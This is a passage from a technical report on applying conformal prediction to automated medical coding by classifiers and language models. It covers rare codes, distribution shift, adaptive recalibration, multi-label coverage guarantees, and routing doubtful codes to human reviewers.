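In the lupus trials, at least three quarters of the ATC codes occurred seven times or fewer. If each code had its own cut-off, those codes would appear on every list, even if the team used every record for calibration. Separate cut-offs are realistic only for the MedDRA organ classes.

A code's cut-off can still be unreliable when the code has the minimum number of records. Ding and colleagues calculate that a code with 10 records has about an 11% chance of true coverage below 80%, so about 107 of every 1,000 such codes would fall that low.

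### Grouping similar codes

Ding and colleagues propose a compromise, which groups classes with similar scores and sets one cut-off per group:

1. Split the calibration records into two parts.
2. In the first part, summarise each class by several points in its distribution of scores, such as the median and the 90th percentile.
3. Group classes with similar summaries, using a standard clustering algorithm.
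4. Use the second part to set one cut-off for each group.

Classes with too few records for step 2 share a general cut-off calculated from all the records in the second part. The method guarantees coverage for each group, but coverage for a single class can be lower, by at most the largest difference between the score distributions of the classes in its group.

The researchers tested this on iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs with 663 classes, some much more common than others. The coverage gap below is the average distance, in percentage points, between each class's coverage and 90%.

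| Calibration images per class, average | One cut-off: gap, list length | Separate cut-offs: gap, list length | Grouped: gap, list length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0, 3.1 | 8.7, 469.4 | 6.9, 3.1 |
| 20 | 7.0, 3.1 | 7.8, 364.0 | 6.4, 3.4 |
| 50 | 7.0, 3.2 | 5.8, 148.7 | 5.7, 3.7 |
| 75 | 7.0, 3.2 | 4.8, 55.3 | 5.3, 3.8 |

Grouping made coverage more even and kept the lists short, but it hardly helped with 10 images per class. The researchers had removed every class with fewer than 250 images, so the test contained no truly rare classes. They recommend a single cut-off when most classes have fewer than about 10 calibration records. By that advice, grouping ATC codes by scores would help little.

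A department can instead group codes by their place in the classification, for example with one cut-off for all diabetes drugs. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) compares the two approaches and describes grouping by scores as better for conformal prediction and grouping by a known hierarchy as better for understanding the data. The hierarchy is more practical for rare codes, because even a code with no calibration records has a place in it. But the guarantee covers the group as a whole, so it could hold because the sets usually include metformin when it is correct, even if they often miss a rarely used diabetes drug.

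### Methods for very rare classes

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, take a different approach and change the score. They divide the probability of each class by the share of training records that belong to it:

adjusted score = probability of the code for this record / share of all records with this code

Suppose a model gives a common drug code a probability of 0.60 and a rare one 0.02. The common code accounts for 30% of all records and the rare one for 0.1%. Dividing each probability by the code's share of records gives adjusted scores of 2 and 20. The rare code now ranks first because it is 20 times as likely for this record as for records overall. The system then sets a single cut-off in the ordinary way, so the 90% average guarantee still holds.

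The researchers compared this method with the two simpler ones on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs with 1,081 species.

| Method | Average species per list | Species with coverage of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 1.57 | 421 |
| Separate cut-offs | 780 | 0 |
| One cut-off, adjusted score | 2.57 | 180 |

One extra species per list more than halved the number of badly covered species. The counts are rough because 69% of the species had fewer than 10 test images.

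They also tried a weighted average of the shared cut-off and each class's separate one. A class with too few records gets a separate cut-off score of 1, the highest possible, which puts it on every list. If the shared cut-off is 0.82 and the separate one has 99% of the weight, the average is 0.9982, so a rare code needs a probability of at least 0.0018 to be listed. On the plant photographs, this weighting shortened the average list from 780 species to 7.6. The proven guarantee falls to 1 − 2 × alpha, or 80%, although measured coverage stayed close to 90%.

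Another version gives chosen classes extra weight. When the researchers used it for 33 species at risk of extinction, coverage for those species rose, the lists grew only slightly, and coverage for the other species did not noticeably fall. A drug safety department could give extra weight to terms that describe serious reactions.

None of these tests involved medical codes or language models. The adjusted score assumes that the model's probabilities reflect how common each code is in the training records, which may not be true of a language model that chooses from a short list of options. The adjustment also cannot help when the right code is missing from the options.

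Newer work has strengthened the theory, but the shortage of data remains. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) proposes a method meant to narrow the difference in coverage between common and rare classes. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) guarantees average coverage across classes, the measure that was 12% in the drug example. A few codes can still have very low coverage under that guarantee if higher coverage on other codes offsets it.

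### Codes with no calibration records

A prediction set can still include a new code if the model can assign that code a probability. A language model that searches the current classification can do this, unlike a classifier trained on last year's codes, but the calibration records provide no evidence of how well it does so.

*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tries to predict a cut-off adjustment for such classes from other information about them. On ImageNet, it achieved 42% of the improvement that ideal adjustments would have brought. However, the researchers created the "new" classes by deleting calibration images of well-represented ones, which the model had already learned to recognise. When they altered the information about these classes to resemble that of genuinely rare plants, the improvement disappeared.

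The rate at which new codes turn up is easier to estimate. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds prediction sets that allow for a label not seen before. Its method is related to the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of codes seen exactly once by the number of records. If 40 codes each occur once in 1,000 calibration records, about 4% of new records should have a code that does not appear in those records. A system that can return only codes from the calibration records would then reach at most about 96% coverage.

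A department can use this estimate to decide whether to add a "new code" option that sends the record to a person. The estimate assumes that new records resemble old ones, so it does not account for a new disease or a new edition of the classification.

### Changes in codes, notes and models

Exchangeability can fail for several reasons in medical coding, and a department's old records remain useful after some changes but not others.

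| Change | Use of the old coded records |
|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model | Run the new model on them and set a new cut-off |
| A new edition splits or moves codes | Recode the affected records first |
| A new drug or disease appears | Keep them, but add examples of the new code |
| The system moves to another hospital | Replace them with records from that hospital |

A new edition of ICD can require a lot of recoding. According to *Public Health Informatics* (2020), ICD-10 has nearly five times as many diagnosis codes as ICD-9. One old code may therefore correspond to several new ones, and the old record may lack the detail needed to choose between them. Annual revisions are much smaller, but they can still affect a common code.

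The wording of records matters as well. *Coding historical causes of death data with Large Language Models* (Pedersen, Islam and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of models on British death records from 1861 to 1901. GPT-4, since replaced by newer models, coded 83% of the causes correctly, and all the models did better on terms that are still in use. Records from two modern hospitals differ far less in wording than old and current records do, but one hospital may write full sentences while the other uses local abbreviations.

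A change of model is the easiest change to miss because the records look the same as before. Even a different temperature or numerical precision can reduce coverage to far below its target, as the earlier test of mismatched settings showed. A department that uses a model through an API can set aside 100 coded records and run them through the model every week. If the model's probabilities for these records shift noticeably, the department should set a new cut-off before accepting more codes.

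The same event can reduce coverage far more on some tasks than on others. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic, with a coverage target of 90%. On records from after July 2020, coverage stayed at 99.9% for one task but fell to 12–22% for three others. Standard tests for changes in the data flagged all eight tasks, so they did not show which ones had failed, which can be determined reliably only with records whose answers are known.

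### A kidney-disease model at a second hospital

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, May 2026) shows how far coverage can fall at another hospital. Eniolade trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease, using 400 patient records from a hospital in Vellore, India, and set the cut-offs using 60 of those patients. Eniolade then applied the models to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

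| | Vellore test patients | Boston patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 61 | 97 |
| Share with kidney disease | 62.5% in the full dataset | 23.7% |
| Coverage, target 90% | 80% to 98% | 21% to 25% |
| Sets with one answer | 92% to 100% | 47% to 100% |

For four of the five models, at least 80% of the Boston sets still had a single answer, so the size of the sets did not show that anything was wrong. The logistic regression model gave every patient one answer and was right for 23.7% of them, the same as the share who had the disease, so it had probably labelled everyone as ill.

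The study tested risk prediction with two possible answers, not the choice of a code from thousands. The test was also deliberately harsh. The Boston data lacked seven of the 24 measurements the models used, and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from Vellore. The Boston patients came from a small demonstration dataset, and Eniolade warns against using the results to estimate performance in any real clinic. The late-2021 death certificates represent a more ordinary change, and the fall in accuracy on them suggests that coverage dropped by only a few percentage points.

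A small sample is still enough to detect a large failure. If true coverage is 90%, coverage in a random sample of 100 records will almost always be between 80% and 98%. A hospital that adopts another hospital's system can have people code 100 of its own records before it accepts any codes automatically. If coverage is far too low, the hospital needs a local calibration set and possibly a different model.

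### Recalibrating on recent records

A rolling window keeps the cut-off up to date. The department adds newly coded records, drops the oldest ones and recalculates the cut-off from the scores of the records in the window. Kladny and colleagues consider frequent recalibration infeasible in clinical practice, but it is more realistic in medical coding, where people already code records every day.

If people code 20 randomly chosen records a day, a window of 1,000 records covers 50 working days. Five weeks after a sudden change, half of the window would still be records from before the change. A window of 200 would adjust within two weeks, but its cut-off would vary more by chance.

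The usual guarantee applies only if new records are exchangeable with those in the window. It holds approximately when records change slowly, but does not apply just after a sudden change. Short windows also make the problem of rare codes worse. A code that occurs once in 10,000 records will be missing from about nine in ten windows of 1,000 records.

### Adjusting alpha after every record

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, offer a guarantee that does not need exchangeability. Their method changes the working alpha after each record:

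new alpha = old alpha + gamma × (target alpha − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the list lacked the right code and 0 otherwise. Gamma is the step size, set at 0.005. With a target of 0.10, each success raises alpha by 0.0005 and each miss lowers it by 0.0045, so nine successes offset one miss. If misses are more frequent than that, alpha falls and the lists get longer.

If alpha starts at 0.10, the share of misses after T records differs from the target by at most (0.9 + gamma) / (T × gamma). This limit holds whatever order the records come in and however they change.

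| Records with known codes | Highest possible share of misses |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.1% |
| 5,000 | 13.6% |
| 10,000 | 11.8% |
| 50,000 | 10.4% |

These are worst cases. In tests on stock prices, Gibbs and Candès found that coverage over two-year periods varied around 90% no more than chance would explain, while a fixed alpha drifted far from it for some stocks. A larger gamma reacts faster but makes the lists swing between too long and too short. The follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), acknowledges that some of the 2021 theory, though not this limit, relies on assumptions that don't suit changing data.

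The guarantee covers only the average miss rate over time, not the rate for a particular week or code, so all the misses could still fall on rare codes. It also requires the system to return every code in the classification when alpha drops below 0. ALIGN could not do that with its limited options, so with GPT-4o-mini its miss rate would stay above 20% however low alpha went.

The method also does not keep lists short. On the three supply-chain tasks where coverage collapsed, Lee found that it raised coverage by 48 to 72 points, but on one of them the sets then held 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers. Retraining the model every quarter raised coverage by 19 points on one task, 16 on another and only 2 on the third. If a department's lists suddenly become very long, no cut-off will give it short lists with good coverage, so it has to improve the model or the search.

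### Learning from codes nobody checked

Both methods need people to supply correct codes, and the online method needs a correct code for every record it learns from. If a department reviews only the long lists, it never learns about errors in the single codes it accepts.

Suppose the department accepts 600 of 1,000 records without review and reviews the other 400. After a change in the notes, 20% of the accepted codes are wrong, but only 5% of the reviewed lists lack the right code. In total, 140 of the 1,000 sets, or 14%, miss the right code. The department sees only the 5% miss rate among reviewed records, so the online method raises alpha. The lists get shorter, and even more wrong codes pass without review.

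*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) presents a method that needs less feedback. The feedback identifies the right answer if it is in the set, and otherwise shows only that the set missed it. This suits a reviewer who can pick a code from the list or reject the whole list. Somebody still has to check every list, including those with one code.

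*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) covers the case in which nobody checks accepted answers. The system asks a person for the right answer on randomly chosen records and returns a set for the rest. Because the choice is random, the checked records represent all the others, including those the system would have accepted. If the department plans to process T records, it sends a share of 1 / (cube root of T) to people.

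The method guarantees that expected coverage comes close to a chosen target over a long run, even if the records change. The last column below applies the method's general formula to a system that chooses among 101 cut-offs, and counts records sent to people as misses.

| Planned records | Share sent to people | Number sent | Largest shortfall from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 53 points |
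| 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 26 points |
| 125,000 | 2% | 2,500 | 11 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 5 points |

Coverage can be much better than these limits, but the guarantee is useful only for very large coding operations. A smaller department can still use the random selection. In the example with 600 accepted codes, a random audit of 5% would check 30 and find about six errors. The department would then estimate about 120 errors among all 600 and lower alpha instead of raising it.

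## What changes when a record needs several codes at once?

When a record can have several right codes, the length of the list no longer shows how sure the model is. Coutinho and colleagues worked with death certificates, which have one underlying cause, so a list of three codes contained at least two wrong ones. A hospital discharge summary can need a dozen codes, so all the codes in a list of twelve may be right.

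### Long lists and complicated patients

When a record needs several codes, a longer list does not necessarily contain more errors. Suppose a model gives ten codes a probability of 0.99 each for one patient. For another patient, only one of four codes applies, and the model gives each a probability of 0.25. The expected number of wrong codes is 0.1 (10 × 0.01) on the first list and 3 (4 × 0.75) on the second. A department that reviewed the longest lists first would therefore start with the patient whose list has fewer expected errors.

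This calculation needs a separate probability for each code. The letter probabilities described earlier add up to 1 across the options, so ten certain diagnoses would get about 0.10 each. Classifiers usually avoid this by converting each label's raw score into its own probability between 0 and 1, as *Applying Conformal Prediction for LLM Multi-Label Text Classification* (Örnbratt, 2025) explains. Language models that write out a list of codes don't produce such scores directly, but a system can ask the model a yes-or-no question about each candidate code, or have it write several complete lists and see which codes recur.

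### Alternatives and codes that apply together

The following record is invented. The patient has four right codes, and the model has given six codes a probability.

| Code | Condition | Probability | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| E11.9 | Type 2 diabetes without complications | 0.98 | Yes |
| J44.9 | Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.95 | Yes |
| I11.9 | Hypertensive heart disease without heart failure | 0.60 | Yes |
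| I11.0 | Hypertensive heart disease with heart failure | 0.35 | No |
| N39.0 | Urinary tract infection | 0.30 | Yes |
| D64.9 | Anaemia | 0.12 | No |

I11.9 and I11.0 are alternatives, because the patient either had heart failure or did not. The diabetes code applies either way. A plain list of six codes doesn't show which codes are alternatives, and a coder who accepted the whole list would record that the patient both had and did not have heart failure.

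A coding tool should therefore group the codes by condition and show I11.9 and I11.0 as one choice. Within each group, the department can use the single-code method from earlier sections. The department still needs another guarantee for the whole record, and there are three main kinds.

### Including every right code

The strictest guarantee is that the list contains all of a record's right codes for at least 90% of records. Cauchois and colleagues extend it to two lists. An inner list should contain only right codes, and an outer list should leave none out:

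chance that (every inner code is right, and every right code is in the outer list) ≥ 1 − alpha

In the example, an inner cut-off of 0.90 gives E11.9 and J44.9, and an outer cut-off of 0.10 gives all six codes. The four codes between the two cut-offs are doubtful.

A separate 90% guarantee for each code would not make the whole list complete 90% of the time, because the errors add up. Even if each correct code had a 95% chance of being on the list, the list for a record with 12 correct codes would be complete only 54% of the time, assuming independent errors. A department could divide the permitted error among all the codes in the system, but Najjar et al. (2025) point out in *Scaling Multi-Label Conformal Prediction with Label Interactions* that this does not suit large numbers of labels. With 365 codes and an overall alpha of 0.10, each code would be allowed an error rate of only 0.027%,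 which requires at least 3,649 calibration records.

Cauchois and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each calibration record one score. The score depends on the right code with the lowest probability for the outer list, and on the wrong code with the highest probability for the inner list. The method then moves the two cut-offs apart until both lists are correct for enough calibration records.

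The drawback is that one obscure diagnosis can determine the score of a record with 15 codes. The outer cut-off has to be low enough to include such diagnoses, so many wrong codes get onto every list.

The lists are less informative when codes are alternatives to each other. If the model's predictions narrow the answer to exactly one of I11.9 and I11.0, the inner list contains neither code and the outer list contains both. The lists therefore also allow the impossible answers "both" and "neither". Cauchois and colleagues suggest returning two versions of the lists in such cases, one for each alternative.

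They also describe how to account for codes that often occur together by linking the labels in a tree. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Source Detection on a Network* (2025) objects that the number of calculations needed to learn this kind of tree grows with the square of the number of labels. That is a serious obstacle for ICD-10-CM, which has 72,000 codes.

### Limiting the share of missed codes

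A department may accept a list that has 11 of 12 right codes, while the first guarantee counts it as a complete failure. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give partial credit instead. For each record, they calculate:

missed share = right codes not on the list / all right codes for the record

The guarantee is that the expected missed share is at most alpha. To find the cut-off, a department starts with a high minimum probability and lowers it until:

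(sum of the missed shares of all calibration records + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ alpha

With 199 calibration records and an alpha of 0.10, the shares of right codes missed on each record can add up to at most 19. If every record has four right codes, up to 76 lists can each lack one of them. Under the first guarantee, only 19 lists could be incomplete, so the cut-off would have to be lower and the lists longer.

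The method requires an error measure that never rises as the list gets longer. The share of correct codes that the list misses meets this condition. The share of listed codes that are wrong does not, because adding a code can raise or lower it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail almost completely for such measures. To fix this, they replace the error at each cut-off with the highest error at that cut-off or any looser one, which works well only if the measure rarely rises as the list grows.

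A test of the method used photographs containing up to 80 types of object, with 4,000 calibration images and a target of 10% for the missed share. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.96%, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points. Because the average was so close to the target, nearly half of the splits probably exceeded 10%, though rarely by more than one point.

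*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) criticises the method for this. In one test, about 21% of trials exceeded the target, and the share was higher on the same collection of photographs. Stricter methods reduce this risk but give longer lists. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) offers a strict version that stays valid as calibration records accumulate, which would suit a department that adds newly coded records weekly.

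Another weakness, which matters more for hospitals, is that the method gives every record the same weight, however many codes it has. Suppose 90 patients have one code each and 10 have 20 codes each. If the lists are complete for the first group and miss half of the codes in the second, the average missed share is 5%. But 100 of the 290 correct codes are missing, or 34%, and all of them belong to the sickest patients. A department should therefore also measure the missed share separately for records with many codes.

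### Limiting the number of wrong codes

Long lists of codes take reviewers more time to check. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* found that its model caught most of the relevant conditions but proposed too many codes, and recommended reducing the number of wrong codes to make less work for reviewers.

Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives*, set a limit on wrong codes and then try to include as many right ones as possible. The user can choose between two limits:

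- The expected number of wrong codes per record is at most k.
- The chance of more than k wrong codes on a record is at most delta.

Fisch and colleagues' method adds codes to a list in order of probability and estimates how many of them are wrong. It stops when the estimate passes a threshold set on calibration records. The method limits the number of wrong codes rather than the false discovery rate (the expected share of listed codes that are wrong) because limiting that rate can produce many empty lists when records have few correct codes.

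The three guarantees can give different lists for the invented patient. The rules in the second column are examples of what calibration might produce.

| Guarantee | Rule | Codes returned | Right codes missed | Wrong codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every right code included | Probability of at least 0.10 | All six | 0 | 2 |
| Limited share of missed codes | Probability of at least 0.33 | E11.9, J44.9, I11.9, I11.0 | 1 | 1 |
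| Limited number of wrong codes | At most 0.50 wrong codes expected | E11.9, J44.9, I11.9 | 1 | 0 |

The expected number of wrong codes in the last row is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.47. Adding I11.0 would raise it to 1.12. All three guarantees are averages over records, so a method that limits missed codes to 10% can still miss one of this patient's four codes.

The first guarantee suits a search for rare side effects, where a missed code could be dangerous. The second suits most hospital coding in which people check the lists. The third is useful when reviewers have little time or a wrong code could lead to an improper payment.

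### FavMac and the severity of diseases

Missing a cancer usually matters more than missing uncomplicated diabetes. *Fast Online Value-Maximizing Prediction Sets with Conformal Cost Control* (Lin, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called FavMac that accounts for this difference. FavMac works with trained classifiers and predates most work on coding with generative language models.

In FavMac, the user gives each code a value if it is right and a penalty if it is wrong. The method ranks the codes by expected value divided by expected penalty, builds the list from the top, and uses calibration records to keep the average penalty within a limit. A second version controls how often the penalty for a single record exceeds the limit.

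Lin and colleagues took their severity weights from the risk-adjustment scores that Medicare uses to set payments to private plans. On this scale, metastatic cancer and acute leukaemia count more than 25 times as much as diabetes without complications. Suppose a cancer code has a weight of 25 and a probability of 0.30, while a diabetes code has a weight of 1 and a probability of 0.90. If every wrong code costs the same, the ratios are:

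- Cancer: 25 × 0.30 / 0.70 = 10.7
- Diabetes: 1 × 0.90 / 0.10 = 9.0

The cancer code comes first, although it is probably wrong. This ranking is reasonable for a tool that reminds doctors of diagnoses they may have forgotten to record. In billing, it would favour the codes that bring in the most money, a serious problem given the overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. If the penalty for a wrong code has the same weight as the value of a right one, the weights cancel out and the ranking depends only on probability.

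The main test used intensive-care records from MIMIC-III. Lin and colleagues hid 30% of the risk-adjustment codes on each record, removed the diagnosis section from the discharge report and had the classifier predict the hidden codes. A second test used 26 weeks of insurance claims to predict codes in the next 26 weeks, which is forecasting rather than coding. The table shows the average severity-weighted value of the correct codes found, on a scale from 0 to 100, with a limit on the expected number of wrong codes.

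| Method | MIMIC-III | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing method, adapted from Cauchois and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Equal error allowance for every code | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| Fisch and colleagues | 1.56 | 1.18 |
| FavMac | 1.64 | 1.22 |

The values are low because a score of 100 would require finding every possible code on one record, and records had on average only 0.4 to 0.8 codes to find. FavMac's value on MIMIC-III is nearly five times that of the all-or-nothing method, but the comparison is uneven because that method limits the chance of even one wrong code, so it returned almost none of the wrong codes the test allowed. FavMac's value was 5% higher than that of the method of Fisch and colleagues. The gap was larger on insurance claims with the stricter kind of limit, where FavMac scored 1.21 and the other method 0.91.

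The limits on wrong codes were also generous, ranging from 5 to 50 points on a 100-point scale. If 100 points stand for all 35 codes in the MIMIC-III task, the methods could return about 2 to 17 wrong codes per record to find less than one hidden code. Few reviewers would accept that, and a department would need results for much tighter limits before choosing between the methods.

### CPTCoder

CPTCoder, a language model system that Wang and colleagues at Yale and Stanford presented in July 2026, addresses the same kind of problem. It uses a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B to assign procedure codes to medical reports. Under constrained decoding, the model writes each code as a single token, which helps prevent mix-ups between similar numbers. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the single tokens lowered the share of predicted codes that were wrong from 36.8% to 24.3%.

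The system calculates confidence from several complete lists of codes, using two formulas:

weight of list i = exp(Li) / (exp(L1) + exp(L2) + ... + exp(LB))

confidence in a code = sum of the weights of all lists that include it

Here Li is the sum of the log probabilities of the code tokens in list i, and B is the number of lists. In this invented example, a patient had a central venous line inserted (36556), possibly with ultrasound guidance (76937), and then had a chest X-ray with one view (71045) or two (71046).

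| List | Weight |
|---|---|
| 36556, 76937, 71045 | 0.55 |
| 36556, 71045 | 0.30 |
| 36556, 76937, 71046 | 0.15 |

The confidence is 1.00 for the line, 0.70 for the ultrasound, 0.85 for the one-view X-ray and 0.15 for the two-view X-ray. The lists also show that the two X-ray codes are alternatives, since they never appear together and their confidences add up to 1. The ultrasound code appears with either of them.

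CPTCoder handles known conflicts with rules from the official CPT book. If two codes are not allowed together, it removes the one with lower confidence. The resulting list is valid, but the removal can hide a doubtful choice, so a reviewer should see both codes when their confidences are close.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 7,735 reports from MIMIC-IV and on 298 radiology reports from another hospital. They deliberately made the MIMIC-IV test hard, with 88% of its reports having a combination of codes that did not occur in training.

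| Model | MIMIC-IV, micro-F1 | Other hospital, micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, no fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| CPTCoder | 0.61 | 0.51 |

CPTCoder's macro-F1 was only 0.20 and 0.25, which suggests that it did poorly on rare codes. The comparison covers only open models, because the MIMIC data agreement forbids sharing the records with third parties.

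Wang and colleagues warn that the confidence scores help to rank codes but are not fully calibrated probabilities. One reason may be that the formula counts only the code tokens and leaves out the separators between codes and the marker that ends the list. Suppose that after the first code, the model has a 95% chance of continuing with one particular second code and a 5% chance of stopping. The second code should get a confidence of 0.95. But because the formula ignores the tokens for continuing or stopping, it gives the short and long lists about the same weight, and the second code gets only about 0.50.

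### Adding a conformal cut-off to CPTCoder

A conformal cut-off does not need calibrated scores, so a hospital could add one to CPTCoder without correcting this bias. To limit the share of missed codes, it would:

1. Fix the model, the number of lists per report and the conflict rules.
2. Have people code a random sample of recent reports that played no part in training.
3. Run CPTCoder on these reports and save the confidence in every code, after applying the conflict rules.
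4. Choose the highest cut-off that meets the limit on missed shares.
5. Measure the missed share on a second sample, including separate figures for long records and rare codes.

With 999 reports and an alpha of 0.10, the missed shares in step 4 can total at most 99. The training reports would be a poor calibration set even if the model had never seen them, because they average 2.2 codes per report, compared with 4.1 in the hard test.

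The lists also limit what the cut-off can achieve, as the candidate list did for ALIGN. If the lists together leave out an average of 12% of each report's correct codes, no useful cut-off can bring the missed share down to 10%. The hospital would have to generate more lists, improve the model or accept a higher alpha.

### A separate decision for each label

*Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach* (Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry, 2025) applies conformal prediction to texts with several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no decision with its own cut-off. The data were Wikipedia comments, with six labels for kinds of toxic language and one for non-toxic comments. The language model was BERT, which is older and classifies text rather than writing it. Örnbratt's thesis on the same approach gives more detail.

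Measured coverage in the thesis was close to the chosen level. This is weak evidence that the same would hold for hospital records, because the average comment had only 1.1 labels, so errors had little chance to add up.

The thesis also compared a split with 60% of the comments for training and 15% for calibration to one with 20% for training and 60% for calibration. The first split gave shorter lists at the same strict error level because it produced a better model. A hospital that has a limited number of coded records and is also training the model should therefore not use most of them for calibration.

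Rare labels caused the same difficulty as rare codes. Only 62 calibration comments in the first split contained a threat. Örnbratt adds a safety margin for small samples, which is 15.5 percentage points for 62 comments, and concludes that no lower error rate is possible for this label. But the margin comes from a loose formula. The exact calculation puts the error rate below 4.7% with 95% confidence when using the most cautious cut-off based on 62 comments.

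Some outputs in the thesis showed uncertainty without any extra calculation. Some comments were labelled both toxic and non-toxic, which is a contradiction, and Örnbratt suggests that comments with no label could go to a person. In a hospital, contradictory codes are an equally good reason for review. An empty list is a clear sign of uncertainty only if every record must have a code. When the list covers a single condition, it may just mean that the patient does not have that condition.

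### What to send to a reviewer

A hospital can send a reviewer whole records or only the doubtful codes. Suppose each of 100 records has 12 proposed codes, and 10% of the codes are doubtful, independently of one another. About 72 records contain at least one doubtful code. A reviewer would check about 860 codes if sent those records in full, but 120 if sent only the doubtful codes. Review time falls by less than the number of codes, because a coder may have to read much of the record to settle one code.

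For most records, the best starting point is to send the doubtful codes, grouped by condition, with the passages that mention them. For the invented patient, the reviewer would get three questions instead of six codes:

| Codes | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| I11.9, I11.0 | Did the patient have heart failure? |
| N39.0 | Did a doctor diagnose a urinary tract infection? |
| D64.9 | Did a doctor diagnose anaemia? |

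E11.9 and J44.9 could pass without review if audits show that codes with similar confidence are rarely wrong. The hospital can apply the earlier section's limits on wrong accepted codes to individual codes, but it should keep all codes from one record in the same sample. Errors within a record often have a common cause, such as a missing page, so 1,200 codes from 100 records contain less information than 1,200 codes from 1,200 different records.

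A reviewer who checks individual codes cannot find a condition that the system never proposed. In the study by Yock and colleagues, most of the missed injury codes were never proposed. The hospital's random audits should therefore cover whole records as well as accepted codes.

The whole record should go to a reviewer when several codes conflict, when one doubtful diagnosis changes the codes for others, or when someone has to decide which diagnosis was the main reason for the stay. An unusual total of relative value units, a measure of work that Medicare uses to set fees, can be another reason. CPTCoder adds up these units for the selected codes. A high total for a short report suggests that the list contains procedures nobody performed, even if the confidence in each code is high.
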